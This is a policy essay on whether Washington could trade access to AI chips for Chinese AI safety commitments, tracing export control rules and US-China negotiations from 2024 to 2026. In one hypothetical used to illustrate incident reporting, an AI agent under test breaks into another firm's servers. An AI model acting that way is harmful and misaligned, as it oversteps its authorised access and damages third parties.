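# Can access to compute be traded for safety commitments between rival powers?

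## What would be traded, and who holds it?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, which supply the processing power known as compute. Companies in the United States and allied countries design and make most of these chips. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time its officials have started from a presumption of refusal. In a chips-for-safety deal, the US would relax this restriction, and in return China would accept commitments about how its developers test, report on and release their AI models.

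In one simple version, Washington would license the sale of 200,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, over one year, to a few named Chinese cloud companies. In return, Beijing would promise that Chinese developers will test their largest models before release for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and that American officials will see the results. If the tests stopped, Washington would not issue the next year's licences.

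Those terms are imaginary, but the United States already sets conditions on licences to export chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, lets officials consider sales of H200 chips to China case by case. The exporter must certify that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the number of the same chips shipped for use in the United States, that they will not delay American orders, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before export to confirm that the chips' speed and memory match the exporter's description. No condition concerns the safety of the models the buyer trains. Washington also collects a 25% tariff, whose legality the Congressional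 Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) treats as open to dispute.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train one, a developer runs trillions of words through it and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. Each adjustment takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, much of which an AI chip does in parallel. A single chip would still need far longer than a human lifetime to train a large model, so developers link many thousands of chips in a data centre and train for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less arithmetic per answer, but that arithmetic is repeated for every question and increases when the model reasons at length before replying.

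Developers also use compute for experiments. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that these experiments yield better methods, which reduce the compute needed for later training, and that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. This is only a weak reason to expect chips to matter less over time, because the owner of the most chips gets the same savings as everyone else and advancing the frontier still takes exponentially more compute.

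Chips suit different tasks, so the seller has some choice over what it sells. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. *Back to the Future*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, explains that Nvidia cut the chip's raw computing power, which made it poor for training large models, but gave it strong memory, which made it very good for running them. Washington could offer only chips of this sort, on the theory that they do less to help China build new models. Rhodium Group doubts that such a sale would be harmless, because a shortage of chips for running models is arguably the more immediate obstacle to spreading AI through China's economy. Selling these chips would also expand the use of models, which some of the safety commitments are supposed to restrain.

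The value of a fixed quantity of chips also depends on how fast the world's supply grows. According to *AI chips*, a regularly updated dataset from the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose a licence covers a shipment equal to 1% of the world's new computing power in the year of signing. If that growth continues, the same shipment two years later would be about 0.16% of that year's new computing power. A deal for a fixed number of a specific chip therefore loses value for the buyer every year, so the buyer will presumably ask for terms that rise over time.

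Developers also don't need to own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, get almost all their compute from cloud companies, which rent out time on machines in their own data centres. So Washington could offer China either hardware shipped to Chinese soil or remote access to hardware kept elsewhere. Remote access would make a promise much easier to enforce, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in an afternoon, whereas nobody can recall a chip from a data centre in China.

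### Who controls the supply

Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, lead in designing AI chips, and they depend on a few manufacturers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) breaks a chip into its main parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the logic, the part that computes. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that supplies data to the logic quickly. TSMC then joins the two in a process that has also been a bottleneck. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only one that can build the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

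*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), which proposes trading access to AI for safety rules, puts the share of the United States and its democratic allies at more than 90% of the chip supply chain's total value. That concentration gives Washington something to offer. A country that the United States refuses to supply with AI chips must make its own, but the best machines for making them, and most of the memory they need, come from the same group of states. Access to that memory can be cut off quickly. Epoch AI estimate that Samsung shipped about 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, and that a new round of American controls then effectively closed the Chinese market. Control over supply has also affected where AI compute goes. Since 2022, about 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China makes for itself.

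Private companies, not the US government, own nearly all of the chips. Epoch AI attributes more than 70% of the world's AI compute to five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). The government has the power to permit or forbid a sale. It can allow Nvidia to sell to a Chinese buyer, which Nvidia will usually be glad to do, but it cannot deliver chips that the company would prefer to send elsewhere. This limit matters now because memory is scarce. Epoch AI found all three memory makers effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. While it lasts, a chip for Shanghai is quite likely one that an American customer does not get, which is why so much of the January 2026 rule concerns American orders.

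Washington also depends on its allies. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how, since 2022, the United States has worked with other countries, particularly the Netherlands and Japan, to keep chipmaking equipment from China. Any offer of that equipment would need the agreement of the governments whose companies build it. Allies would have clear reason to object if they thought Washington was selling its own chips to China while asking them to hold back their machines.

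### How US export controls work

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses, which companies need a licence to export to certain destinations. Before 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, American policy let firms sell China a wide range of chip products. The major change came on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* added advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips to the list for China, and made denial the default for most licence applications. It also extended the controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, without which chips made in Taiwan might not have been covered.

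Later rules closed loopholes in this one. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that from November 2023 an exporter needed a licence to send such chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. Chinese companies could still rent the chips until November 2026, when another rule required a licence for chips bound for any data centre that supplies Chinese companies with "significant" compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing power. The strongest chips covered by the January rule are rated at just under 21,000 units each, so about 570 of them would reach the threshold.

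The same office now licenses both purchases and large-scale rentals of compute, which makes a bargain easier to put together. The US government refuses much of what China wants by default, so each permission is a concession it can offer. It can also act quickly, because the 2018 Act lets the Bureau change its rules without prior notice or public comment. Chinese negotiators will know that the Bureau can withdraw a permission just as quickly.

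### What the buyer would promise

Safety commitments come in several kinds, and they ask for quite different sacrifices.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, usually before its developer releases it. O'Keefe describes one in which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, posed as attackers and tried to use language models to plan a more viable biological attack. The models of the time gave answers that were inconsistent, wrong or easy to find on the internet. A commitment to evaluate would require developers to run such tests on each new frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) and perhaps to share the results with someone else. The burden on developers is modest, since they would need only to assign some staff and delay release by some weeks.

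Incident reporting means telling the other government when something has gone wrong. Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer with little supervision, and finds that the agent has broken into another firm's servers. Under the deal, Beijing would tell Washington within, say, three days and explain how the company stopped it. Reporting costs little money, but it requires a government to describe a weakness in its own systems to the adversary best placed to exploit it.

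A deployment limit restricts whether and how a developer may release a model. If an evaluation showed that a model gave real help with making a pathogen, the developer might have to keep it on its own servers, behind filters and monitoring, rather than release it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, run and alter. A stricter agreement could also limit what developers train. These promises are the hardest to make because they mean losing customers and influence.

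Evaluations and deployment limits work best in combination. In O'Keefe's scheme, an evaluation determines whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, its release is subject to common rules, which in many cases would require only basic safeguards and in others much tighter ones. Each state handles all other models as it likes. O'Keefe concedes that the content of the rules is an open question because nobody yet knows how to solve all the safety problems they would address, so a treaty would have to specify a standard that engineers are still developing.

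### Why a rival is a different kind of customer

The United States already trades chips for good behaviour with countries that are not its rivals. In May 2025 it announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that would, according to CNAS, let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with the security measures still to be settled. CNAS supports the arrangement on condition of safeguards, because it worries that China might gain access to the chips or that the Gulf states might one day overtake the United States in compute. American planners do not expect the Emirates to use the chips against the United States.

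According to the October 2022 U.S. export rule, the Chinese government uses advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to track its own citizens. These fears may be exaggerated, but they are the official grounds for the controls, and a safety commitment answers none of them. China could test every AI model faithfully, report every accident, hold back every dangerous release, and still use the same chips to simulate a warhead. Washington could therefore lose even if China kept its word, whereas a seller dealing with a client loses mainly if the client cheats. In a chips-for-safety deal, Washington would accept more danger from China's military and surveillance uses of chips in return for less danger from unsafe AI.

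A deal might try to confine the chips to civilian work, but the Bureau doubts that outsiders can tell civilian from military users in China, where state policy joins the two sectors. O'Keefe worries that even between states on fairly good terms, a badly designed scheme could let a recipient break the agreement and keep the compute. The scheme therefore has to provide useful benefits that the recipient can't keep if it defects.

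The obvious remedy is access that the supplier can end at any time. A small ally may accept that, but China has less reason to. According to Rhodium Group, a core principle of Beijing's security policy is to avoid leaving the country's safety and economic stability at the mercy of its chief adversary. The more easily Washington can withdraw an offer, the better the offer protects Washington, but the less a government with that principle will want to rely on it. Beijing might take the chips anyway and use the time to build up its own industry. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the controls have already sped up that effort.

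Friendly states have less to offer in exchange for compute, even if the considerations above seem to favor trading only with them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places the United States and China far ahead of every other country in AI development, and a promise to test frontier models before release means little from a state that trains none. Most of the risk from powerful models built outside US jurisdiction lies with China, the country Washington has the strongest reasons not to supply.

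## What have Washington and Beijing bargained over so far?

Since 2024 Washington has tightened and loosened China's access to AI chips several times, and the two governments have held their first official talks on the dangers of AI. A chips-for-safety deal would combine these two lines of negotiation, which have so far been almost entirely separate. Chinese officials did raise chips at the first meeting on AI risk, but the American side had already refused to bargain over them.

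### Geneva, May 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Washington sent technology specialists led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. The head of Beijing's delegation, Yang Tao, was a diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

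The Americans came to compare how each government assesses and manages AI risks, and they also complained about China's misuse of AI. According to the Chinese government, its delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. US officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation, which ruled out trading access to chips for safety commitments before anyone had proposed it.

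Beijing's choice of delegates may not mean that it cared about export controls rather than safety. Foreign ministries commonly lead first meetings of this kind, and a government that thinks the controls are doing it serious harm will naturally say so at the first opportunity. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI, in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China got no chips in return, and within three weeks Washington announced new export controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The promise required little of either side, because neither was known to be planning to let AI make that decision.

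### Chips for magnets and money

The Trump administration, in office from January 2025, was willing to bargain with export controls, but it wanted things other than safety commitments in return. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, in China. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Sales stopped, but in July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

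Two cabinet members explained the reversal as part of a trade settlement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks in Geneva and London that spring. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to the agreement on magnets. China makes most of the world's rare earth magnets, which go into electric motors and guided weapons, and had begun to restrict their export in April. Both men spoke after the decision, which Nvidia had lobbied hard for, and they may have been making it sound more diplomatic than it was. The exchange is clearer with chip-design software. Washington blocked its sale to China in May 2025 and lifted the block in early July, once the two sides had settled terms for rare earth shipments.

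In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip and AMD's equivalent, the MI308. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that US officials expected 15% or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

Washington and Beijing traded concessions on export controls again in the autumn. In late September the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of, which covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Beijing responded in October with sweeping new controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to "effectively eliminate"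 its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, halt the flow of fentanyl ingredients to the United States, and stop retaliating against American chip makers. Washington suspended the September rule for a year. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had also discussed chips, but not Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest line.

The Busan agreement is probably the closest precedent for how a chips-for-safety deal would work. One government relaxed an export control for a fixed term, and the other made promises about its own conduct. But those promises concerned mineral sales, which American importers could check by seeing whether their orders arrived.

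### The H200 licence

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, and that AMD could sell its comparable MI325X. In exchange, the US government would receive a 25% fee, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. Trump said he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively, but he did not report any promise by Xi in return.

He gave domestic reasons for the policy, saying it would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. When the rule followed in January, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

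The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It allows case-by-case review of applications if the exporter can certify a list of conditions, but it does not itself approve any sale. The table lists the main conditions in the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security and the interest each appears to serve.

| Subject | What the exporter must certify or supply | Interest served |
|---|---|---|
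| Performance | Total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, for a chip already on sale in the United States | Holding back the strongest chips |
| Volume | Computing power sent to China and Macau of no more than 50% of that sent to US customers, for the same chip, since it first went on sale | Keeping the American lead |
| Supply | No delay to American orders, and no diversion of factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users | American buyers |
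| Use | No military, military-intelligence or weapons use | Military security |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers based in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, with the buyer's screening procedures | Military security |
| Trained models | Cloud companies and their customers will not pass on model weights to undisclosed users without the Bureau's authorisation | Control over who gets the model |
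| Testing | Confirmation of the chip's specifications by an independent American laboratory, on American soil | Honest description of the goods |

The volume cap limits Nvidia's total H200 shipments to China to half its total H200 shipments to American customers. This is tighter than it looks, because American customers move on to newer chips, and when they stop buying the H200, the ceiling stops rising. Unless the Bureau rewrites the rule, the permission will then be worth less each year.

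The condition on trained models comes closest to a safety commitment. A Chinese developer that rents licensed H200s from a cloud company may not transfer the resulting weights (the model's parameters) to an end user whom the exporter has not disclosed, unless the Bureau agrees. Read literally, this could stop the developer from publishing an open-weight model trained on those chips. The Bureau may not intend this, and "end user" may mean something narrower here than the general public. Even on the broad reading, the condition would limit release without setting a safety standard. It would apply equally to a harmless model and to one that could help make a pathogen, and the developer could still train and use the dangerous one privately.

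The condition does show that Washington is willing to regulate what foreign customers do with the product of American chips, as well as where the chips go. Adding a duty to run safety tests would take one more paragraph in the same certificate, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce it. The Bureau's testing requirement has so far applied to the chip before it leaves the country, when checking is easy.

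The 25% charge is not in the rule. Trump imposed it through a proclamation signed on 14 January and published as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The proclamation places an import duty on certain advanced chips, but exempts those for use in American data centres, research, start-ups and much else. Its main text does not mention China, but the duty applies to chips bound for China because they have to enter the United States first. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), another law firm's summary, points out that the easier review covers only exports from the United States, while shipments from other countries still face a presumption of refusal. The laboratory tests must also take place in the United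 States. The importer pays the 25% when the chips arrive, and the proclamation rules out the refund that customs law often allows on goods that are re-exported. The charge is presumably an import duty because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Washington had built an elaborate system for attaching conditions to chip exports and collecting payment from the seller, but it asked nothing of the Chinese government. Beijing did not treat the offer as a favour. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that by the day the Bureau released the rule, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200.

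### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists an initial Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft, purchases of at least $17 billion a year of American farm goods, and a promise to address shortages of rare earths. It also announces a Board of Trade through which the two governments will manage trade in "non-sensitive goods". That wording presumably excludes AI chips from the only permanent body the two governments have created for bargaining over trade.

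The document doesn't mention AI or chips. Yet the two presidents discussed AI in Beijing and agreed to begin talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which describes the planned meeting as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under Trump. The statement's purpose was to advertise sales, and perhaps the White House left out the talks because they involved no sale and there was little to announce.

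In DigiChina's Stanford forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang found the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*, from the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, reports that the two governments' published accounts disagreed about what would happen next on rare earth controls. That is a bad sign for a deal on AI, where the terms would be much harder to define than a shipment of rare earths.

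Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced the two governments' first written commitments on AI since Trump's return to office. American documents now call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about SI incidents.

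China's version is nearly identical, except that it calls the technology AI. State news agency Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel seventh among eight results. The list includes an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods but does not mention chips or export controls.

Here both governments put the same AI commitment in writing, but it requires very little of them. A channel lets officials report an incident, but neither published version obliges them to use it, sets a deadline or specifies what they must disclose. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not even define an incident. At preparatory talks the Americans had proposed a more specific alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the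 published texts contain no such threshold.

Washington also did not want the dialogue to grow into regulation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. An official who takes this view might still accept a bilateral contract in which China tests its models in exchange for chips, but would be less likely to accept the common rules on testing and release that some versions of such a deal need.

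The September fact sheet also shows a risk of bargains like the one made at Busan, since Washington was in effect negotiating a third time for something it had already made concessions to get. At Busan in October 2025, China promised to effectively eliminate its rare earth controls. In May 2026, it promised to address American concerns about shortages. In September, The Korea Times reports, the two countries were still working on those concerns, with the aim of getting shipments back to "appropriate levels".

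### November 2026: a restriction and a handshake

In the week of the next summit, Washington closed off a large part of the compute China could still reach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), announced a rule requiring licences for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau filed the text on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. The rule came into force on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day.

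The release, unusually, describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had also led the American side in arranging the incident channel. The department that negotiated with China on AI safety therefore also helped write the rule on China's access to compute, and Bessent was the official best placed to offer one for the other.

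There is no public sign that he did. The Bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing controls through third countries, and its announcement does not describe anything China could do to have the rule lifted. Domestic pressure may better explain the timing. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to control remote access. Tang also reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The administration may have wanted to look firm before a friendly summit. Officials may also have meant to use the rule as leverage in later talks, but it would work better as leverage if China knew what it had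 to do to have the rule lifted.

In Shenzhen, the two presidents spoke warmly but vaguely about AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", while Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The article doesn't mention chips or the incident channel agreed eight weeks earlier.

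Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but did not say what they would be. The wording is also uncertain, since the financial news site BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders had agreed on "minimum" guardrails. Xinhua's account does not mention guardrails. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two presidents as favoring different approaches.

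Bessent then announced a firmer result on 20 November, when he told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but the Lima statement was a written affirmation. Voice of America found no mention of the November agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or only that an officer switches the system on.

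The matters Trump and Xi left unresolved include AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the truce.

### What chip access bought

In the published record, Washington has exchanged access to chips and chip technology for money, promises on rare earths, and some measure of trade peace. The money came first as a 15% share of revenue and then as a 25% duty. Relaxing controls in 2025 also helped end two rounds of retaliation. No published licence rule or summit statement makes access conditional on a safety commitment. The Bureau does not publish individual licences, so a private condition could exist, but either government would have little reason to keep a promise to test models secret, since both have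 been eager to announce much smaller achievements.

Chips may have contributed to the safety talks indirectly, because the concessions of 2025 calmed the trade war enough for the summits that produced the dialogue and the channel. Two governments in the middle of a trade war are unlikely to set up a hotline. But the timing fits badly with any closer connection. Chinese officials came to Geneva in 2024 while strict chip controls were in place. Washington made H200 sales possible in January 2026, when it had no AI dialogue with Beijing. Xi spoke in favor of human control of AI in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect. If China had been trading cooperation on safety for compute, it would have had good reason to withhold that cooperation then.

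More likely, China's concessions so far have been too small to require anything in return. Beijing gave up almost nothing by agreeing to a conversation and a telephone line, and it may well want both for its own protection. Asking China to run evaluations whose results American officials could see, or to limit what its companies release, would be a different kind of request. Washington has not made such a request in any public text, so we can't tell from the record what Beijing would want in return, or whether it would agree at all.

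## Who wants to trade chips for safety, and who refuses?

Former officials, researchers and AI executives disagree about whether Washington should offer China a chips-for-safety deal. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the recent interest in talks to April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. Most Chinese developers publish their models as open weights. If one of them built an equivalent of Mythos and published it that way, anyone could download it.

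### Loosening the controls to get a pact

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, supported the chip controls when they were new. In 2026, after eight days in China promoting a book on AI, he argued in The New York Times that they had failed. He wants an agreement with China on AI safety. He told The Wire China in May that he would not give up the controls unilaterally, but that removing or loosening them to get such an agreement would be "a trade worth considering".

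Mallaby separates the danger that China might use AI against the United States from the danger that criminals or terrorists might use it against anyone. During the Cold War, he says, deterrence dealt with the Soviet Union while a separate non-proliferation regime kept nuclear weapons from terrorists. He thinks criminals and terrorists are the more likely danger with AI, and that open-weight models make it worse because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can switch the models off. In the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast debate *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he gave the example of a cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT. Both developers cut off the attackers' access, which they could not have done with a downloaded model.

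Under his pact, each government would review models before release, roughly as regulators review medicines, and neither would allow powerful open-weight models. He argues that other countries would have to follow because none can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. He thinks Washington would give up little by making the concession, since the controls have slowed China only "a bit".

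Mallaby's optimism about Beijing is based on about 30 conversations with academics, executives and others. To his surprise, people raised AI safety before he did, and one chief executive was unsure how much longer the company could keep its models open. But the man who translated his book warned him that this was an elite conversation, and that the Communist Party mostly wanted to accelerate AI. The trip is decent evidence against the belief, common among people Mallaby met in Washington, that people in China don't care about AI safety, but it is much weaker evidence of what the Party would sign.

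Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and is now Mallaby's colleague at CFR, argued against the trade in the podcast. He agreed that open-weight models are a serious problem and that no government wants one that makes biological weapons easy to build. But he saw this as a reason not to offer chips, because if restraint is in China's own interest, China can accept it without them. He pointed out that American and Soviet officials quietly cooperated on locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon, even though their countries opposed each other on almost everything else.

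Mallaby's best answer is that the two countries' interests only partly overlap. He expects China to restrict Mythos-class models at home because they would threaten the stability of Chinese networks. But Beijing might still let companies export open-weight versions, and might even welcome the trouble they caused in the West. Washington might therefore have to offer chips in return for a limit on exports, even though China would restrict the models at home anyway.

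But if the controls barely slow China, as Mallaby argues, then lifting them gives Beijing little, and it should offer little in return. He could reply that the controls have badly disrupted some of China's most important companies and are, in his words, "an act of aggression", so Beijing may want them gone whatever their effect on its models. Yet if Beijing sees the controls as an injury, it may not think it owes anything for their removal.

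A pact would also be hard to write. Mallaby reports an objection from Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School, who says a treaty can define a nuclear weapon, but it is difficult for a legal text to separate an AI system's harmless uses from its harmful ones.

### A club, or common rules

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe also proposes using access to AI as an inducement, but he would offer it to members of a club built around the United States and its democratic allies. Members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments, partly through export controls. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing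 access to advanced hardware and software.

O'Keefe worries about members that defect and keep the compute. This risk is greater with chips than with subsidised use of finished models, because an expelled member could easily keep chips on its own soil but would struggle to keep its access to the models.

O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join the club. In 2024 he noted that China had shown some openness to preventing an AI catastrophe and was also trying to build an independent chip industry. If that industry succeeds, China would lose much less by being outside the club and could supply chips to other countries the club had excluded. The scheme also works best if governments regulate their own developers in good faith, and O'Keefe admits that they may be tempted to regulate national champions leniently.

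*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes replacing all the chip controls with a treaty that would restrict AI development only if models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A network of national AI safety institutes, with China added, would judge whether a model was safe. Both countries would govern compute on equal terms. This would largely address Beijing's complaint about unequal treatment, but Washington would have to accept foreign judgements about American models, and the present administration has shown no sign of doing so.

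### Keeping safety talks free of trades

Scott Singer, who co-directs work on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wants the US and Chinese governments to discuss safety without discussing chips. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says that any chips-for-safety deal "ought to be rejected in 2026, just as it was rejected in 2024". He gives almost no argument for this, but his evidence that talks could now succeed suggests one. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's. If Chinese researchers already run such tests for their own reasons, Washington may not need to offer chips in exchange for them.

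Singer would have the two sides start by sharing how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But he thinks neither side should explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, argue more fully for separation. They think technical experts should meet regularly to compare methods, not to negotiate, and that neither country should make its own safety measures depend on the other's. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, because the two governments had to negotiate only when and where to make it.

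They reject the trade that Mallaby would consider, in which Washington lets China have more powerful chips and China restrains its open models. China would see American pressure on open models as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Washington would also be asking China to restrain open models while the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages them.

This kind of exchange can survive a quarrel over chips, which is a great advantage, but it produces only measures that each country would take anyway. If Beijing restricts dangerous models at home but accepts the spread of open-weight versions abroad, exchanging testing methods will not change its mind. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and release restrictions might come later, once the two sides have built some trust. Waiting for that trust is reasonable if there are years to spare, but less so if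 Chinese developers are months away from a model like Mythos.

### Tightening the controls first

McGuire would keep chips out of the safety talks too, but he expects the talks to achieve little until China is further behind. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he gives Washington three options. It could loosen the controls and hope that China keeps its promises. It could apply "maximum pressure", tightening the controls to widen the American lead. Or it could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. He rejects the first option because it relies on China's goodwill, and the third because it risks a disaster.

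McGuire argues for pressure because he thinks Beijing cares more about catching up than about terrorists misusing AI. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they say Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. In his view, Beijing will refuse any limit that might stop it from closing the gap with the United States for as long as it believes it can close it. He puts the gap at eight months and thinks much tighter controls could widen it to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on Chinese AI in exchange for modest limits on American AI. He thinks Beijing would keep its word because it would expect the United States to use its superior models to detect cheating.

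McGuire's plan also ends in a trade, but the United States would offer restraint on its own AI instead of chips. The plan depends heavily on how Beijing reacts to falling behind. A government that believes arms control helped ruin the Soviet Union might respond to a widening gap by racing harder or stealing more. McGuire also says that any agreement made now would be impossible to verify. Better AI might help American analysts spot a violation, but he doesn't explain how it would let them see what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

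The consultant Paul Triolo doubts that safety talks would survive such a campaign. According to the news site Domino Theory, he wrote that a strategy of publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". McGuire would reply that China has an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists whether or not Washington criticizes it publicly.

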